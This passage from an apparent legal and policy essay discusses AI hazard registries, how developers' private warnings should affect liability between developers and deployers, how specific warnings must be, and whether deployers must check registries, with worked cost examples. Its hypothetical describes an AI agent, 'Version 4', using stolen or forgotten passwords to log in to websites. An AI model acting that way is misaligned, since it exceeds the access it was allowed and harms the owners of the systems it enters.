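A developer that emails its customers about a hazard but doesn't file it in the registry gets most of the benefit of warning people with less of the embarrassment. It can still blame the customer if an accident follows, while rivals, journalists, officials and prospective buyers may not hear about the hazard. This is a serious objection to counting private warnings, because counting them would make filing partly optional under a law meant to create a public record.

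Suppose the developer expects a public filing to cost it $2 million in lost sales, and thinks it has a one-in-four chance of a $1 million penalty if it doesn't file. The expected penalty is $250,000, so not filing is much cheaper. The penalty would have to exceed $8 million for filing to be cheaper.

The obvious reply is to penalise the developer more heavily and leave the deployer responsible for what it knew. Some people would instead bar the developer from using the email to reduce its share, while still letting the wholesaler use it against the freight company. That would punish the right company, but it would also change how the freight company responds to the email. The table counts only the freight company's costs and assumes that the rule cuts its final share from 60% to 10%.

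| Freight company's share | Carry on unchanged | Clerk approves each login | Suspend the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $60,000 | $25,000 | $40,000 |
| 10% | $10,000 | $12,500 | $40,000 |

The freight company saves money by hiring the clerk if it bears 60% of the loss, but by ignoring the warning if it bears 10%. A penalty paid to the state does not affect that choice, because it does not change the company's share of the loss.

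Ignoring private warnings could also lead developers to send fewer of them. A developer that misses the filing deadline would have less reason to email anyone late, although a late email is far better than none. The legislature could instead require developers to send the registry a copy of any hazard warning on the same day they send it to customers. A message with thousands of recipients rarely stays private, so the chance of detecting a violation would be much higher than one in four, and the penalty could be lower than $8 million.

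This only partly makes up for a missing filing, because businesses that never received the email remain uninformed. If one of them causes a loss, the developer should bear nearly all of it.

### How specific a warning must be

A warning should count against a deployer only as far as it would change what a sensible deployer does. If any warning counted, developers would send hundreds of vague ones and blame deployers for whatever followed. These invented examples show the difference between a vague warning and a useful one.

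| Warning | What a careful deployer does | How far it should count |
|---|---|---|
| "AI agents can make mistakes. Check important results." | Nothing new | Hardly at all |
| "Version 4 may take unexpected actions when it can log in to websites." | Asks which actions, how often and how to prevent them | As a reason to ask, and for what a prompt answer would have revealed |
| "Version 4 used stolen or forgotten passwords in 12 of 4,000 test runs. Approve each login until March 15." | Approves logins or suspends the agent | Fully |

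The most useful details are the model version, the behaviour, the conditions that trigger it, roughly how often it occurs and what the deployer can do about it. The frequency lets a deployer estimate its own risk, as the freight company could have done. A developer that doesn't know the frequency should say so, since "we have seen it three times and are still looking" is much more informative than saying the behaviour "may" occur.

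The deployer must also be able to tell who sent the warning. Criminals send false security alerts to make people click on links, so a careful business that gets a message from an unfamiliar address will take a few minutes to check with the developer before shutting down an important system. Warnings from sources other than the developer can count too. A detailed post by a respected research group may be more reliable than the developer's own account, while an anonymous complaint on a forum usually justifies no more than a question.

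Honest doubt should count for less here than in land disputes, where an English judge once accepted it as good faith. If the operations manager thought the email had only a 50% chance of being accurate (and that there was no risk otherwise), the chance of the loss would fall from 2% to 1%. The expected loss would still be $50,000, more than the cost of suspending the agent. The manager could reasonably reject suspension only if they put the chance that the email was accurate below 40%, and the cheaper option of a clerk would make sense well below that.

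### Should deployers have to check the registry?

Constructive notice would treat every deployer as knowing every public entry in the registry, even a florist that uses a chatbot to answer customers' questions. This would be too harsh on small deployers. It would also be too generous to developers, which could fill the registry with minor hazards and stop emailing warnings to their customers. A developer that has its customers' addresses has no good reason to make them search the registry.

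Negligence law can impose a narrower duty. *Operational Agency* (2026) draws on a 1932 American case about tugboats that lost their barges in a storm. The court held that the tugs should have carried radios to receive weather forecasts, although most tugs did not. *Operational Agency* argues that the availability of AI safety logs and risk assessments similarly creates a duty to act on them. The comparison is reasonable only if the information is as easy to get and as useful as a weather forecast. The public lists that China publishes and New York plans to publish contain no hazards, so failing to check them could hardly be negligent.

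If a registry did publish hazards, checking it would be worthwhile for some deployers. Suppose a weekly check takes 15 minutes of an employee's time at $60 an hour, or $780 a year. If the freight company has a 5% chance each year of finding a hazard like the one in the email, and hiring the clerk in response would save it $65,000 in expected costs each time, the check is worth $3,250 a year. For a florist whose worst plausible loss is $2,000, the check is worth at most about $2 a year by the same calculation. The duty to check should therefore depend on what a deployer's agent can reach and how much damage it could do there.

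Automatic alerts would make the registry easier for everyone to check. Illinois already requires large developers to publish the risk summaries in their release reports in a machine-readable format. If registry entries were also machine-readable, a deployer's software could check every morning for new hazards affecting the model version it runs.

The case for a duty to check the registry is strongest for models that anyone can download. The developer may not know who is running a copy, so it cannot contact them, and it cannot repair or switch off the copies itself. For a business that gives such a model access to other people's systems, the registry may be the only source of official warnings.
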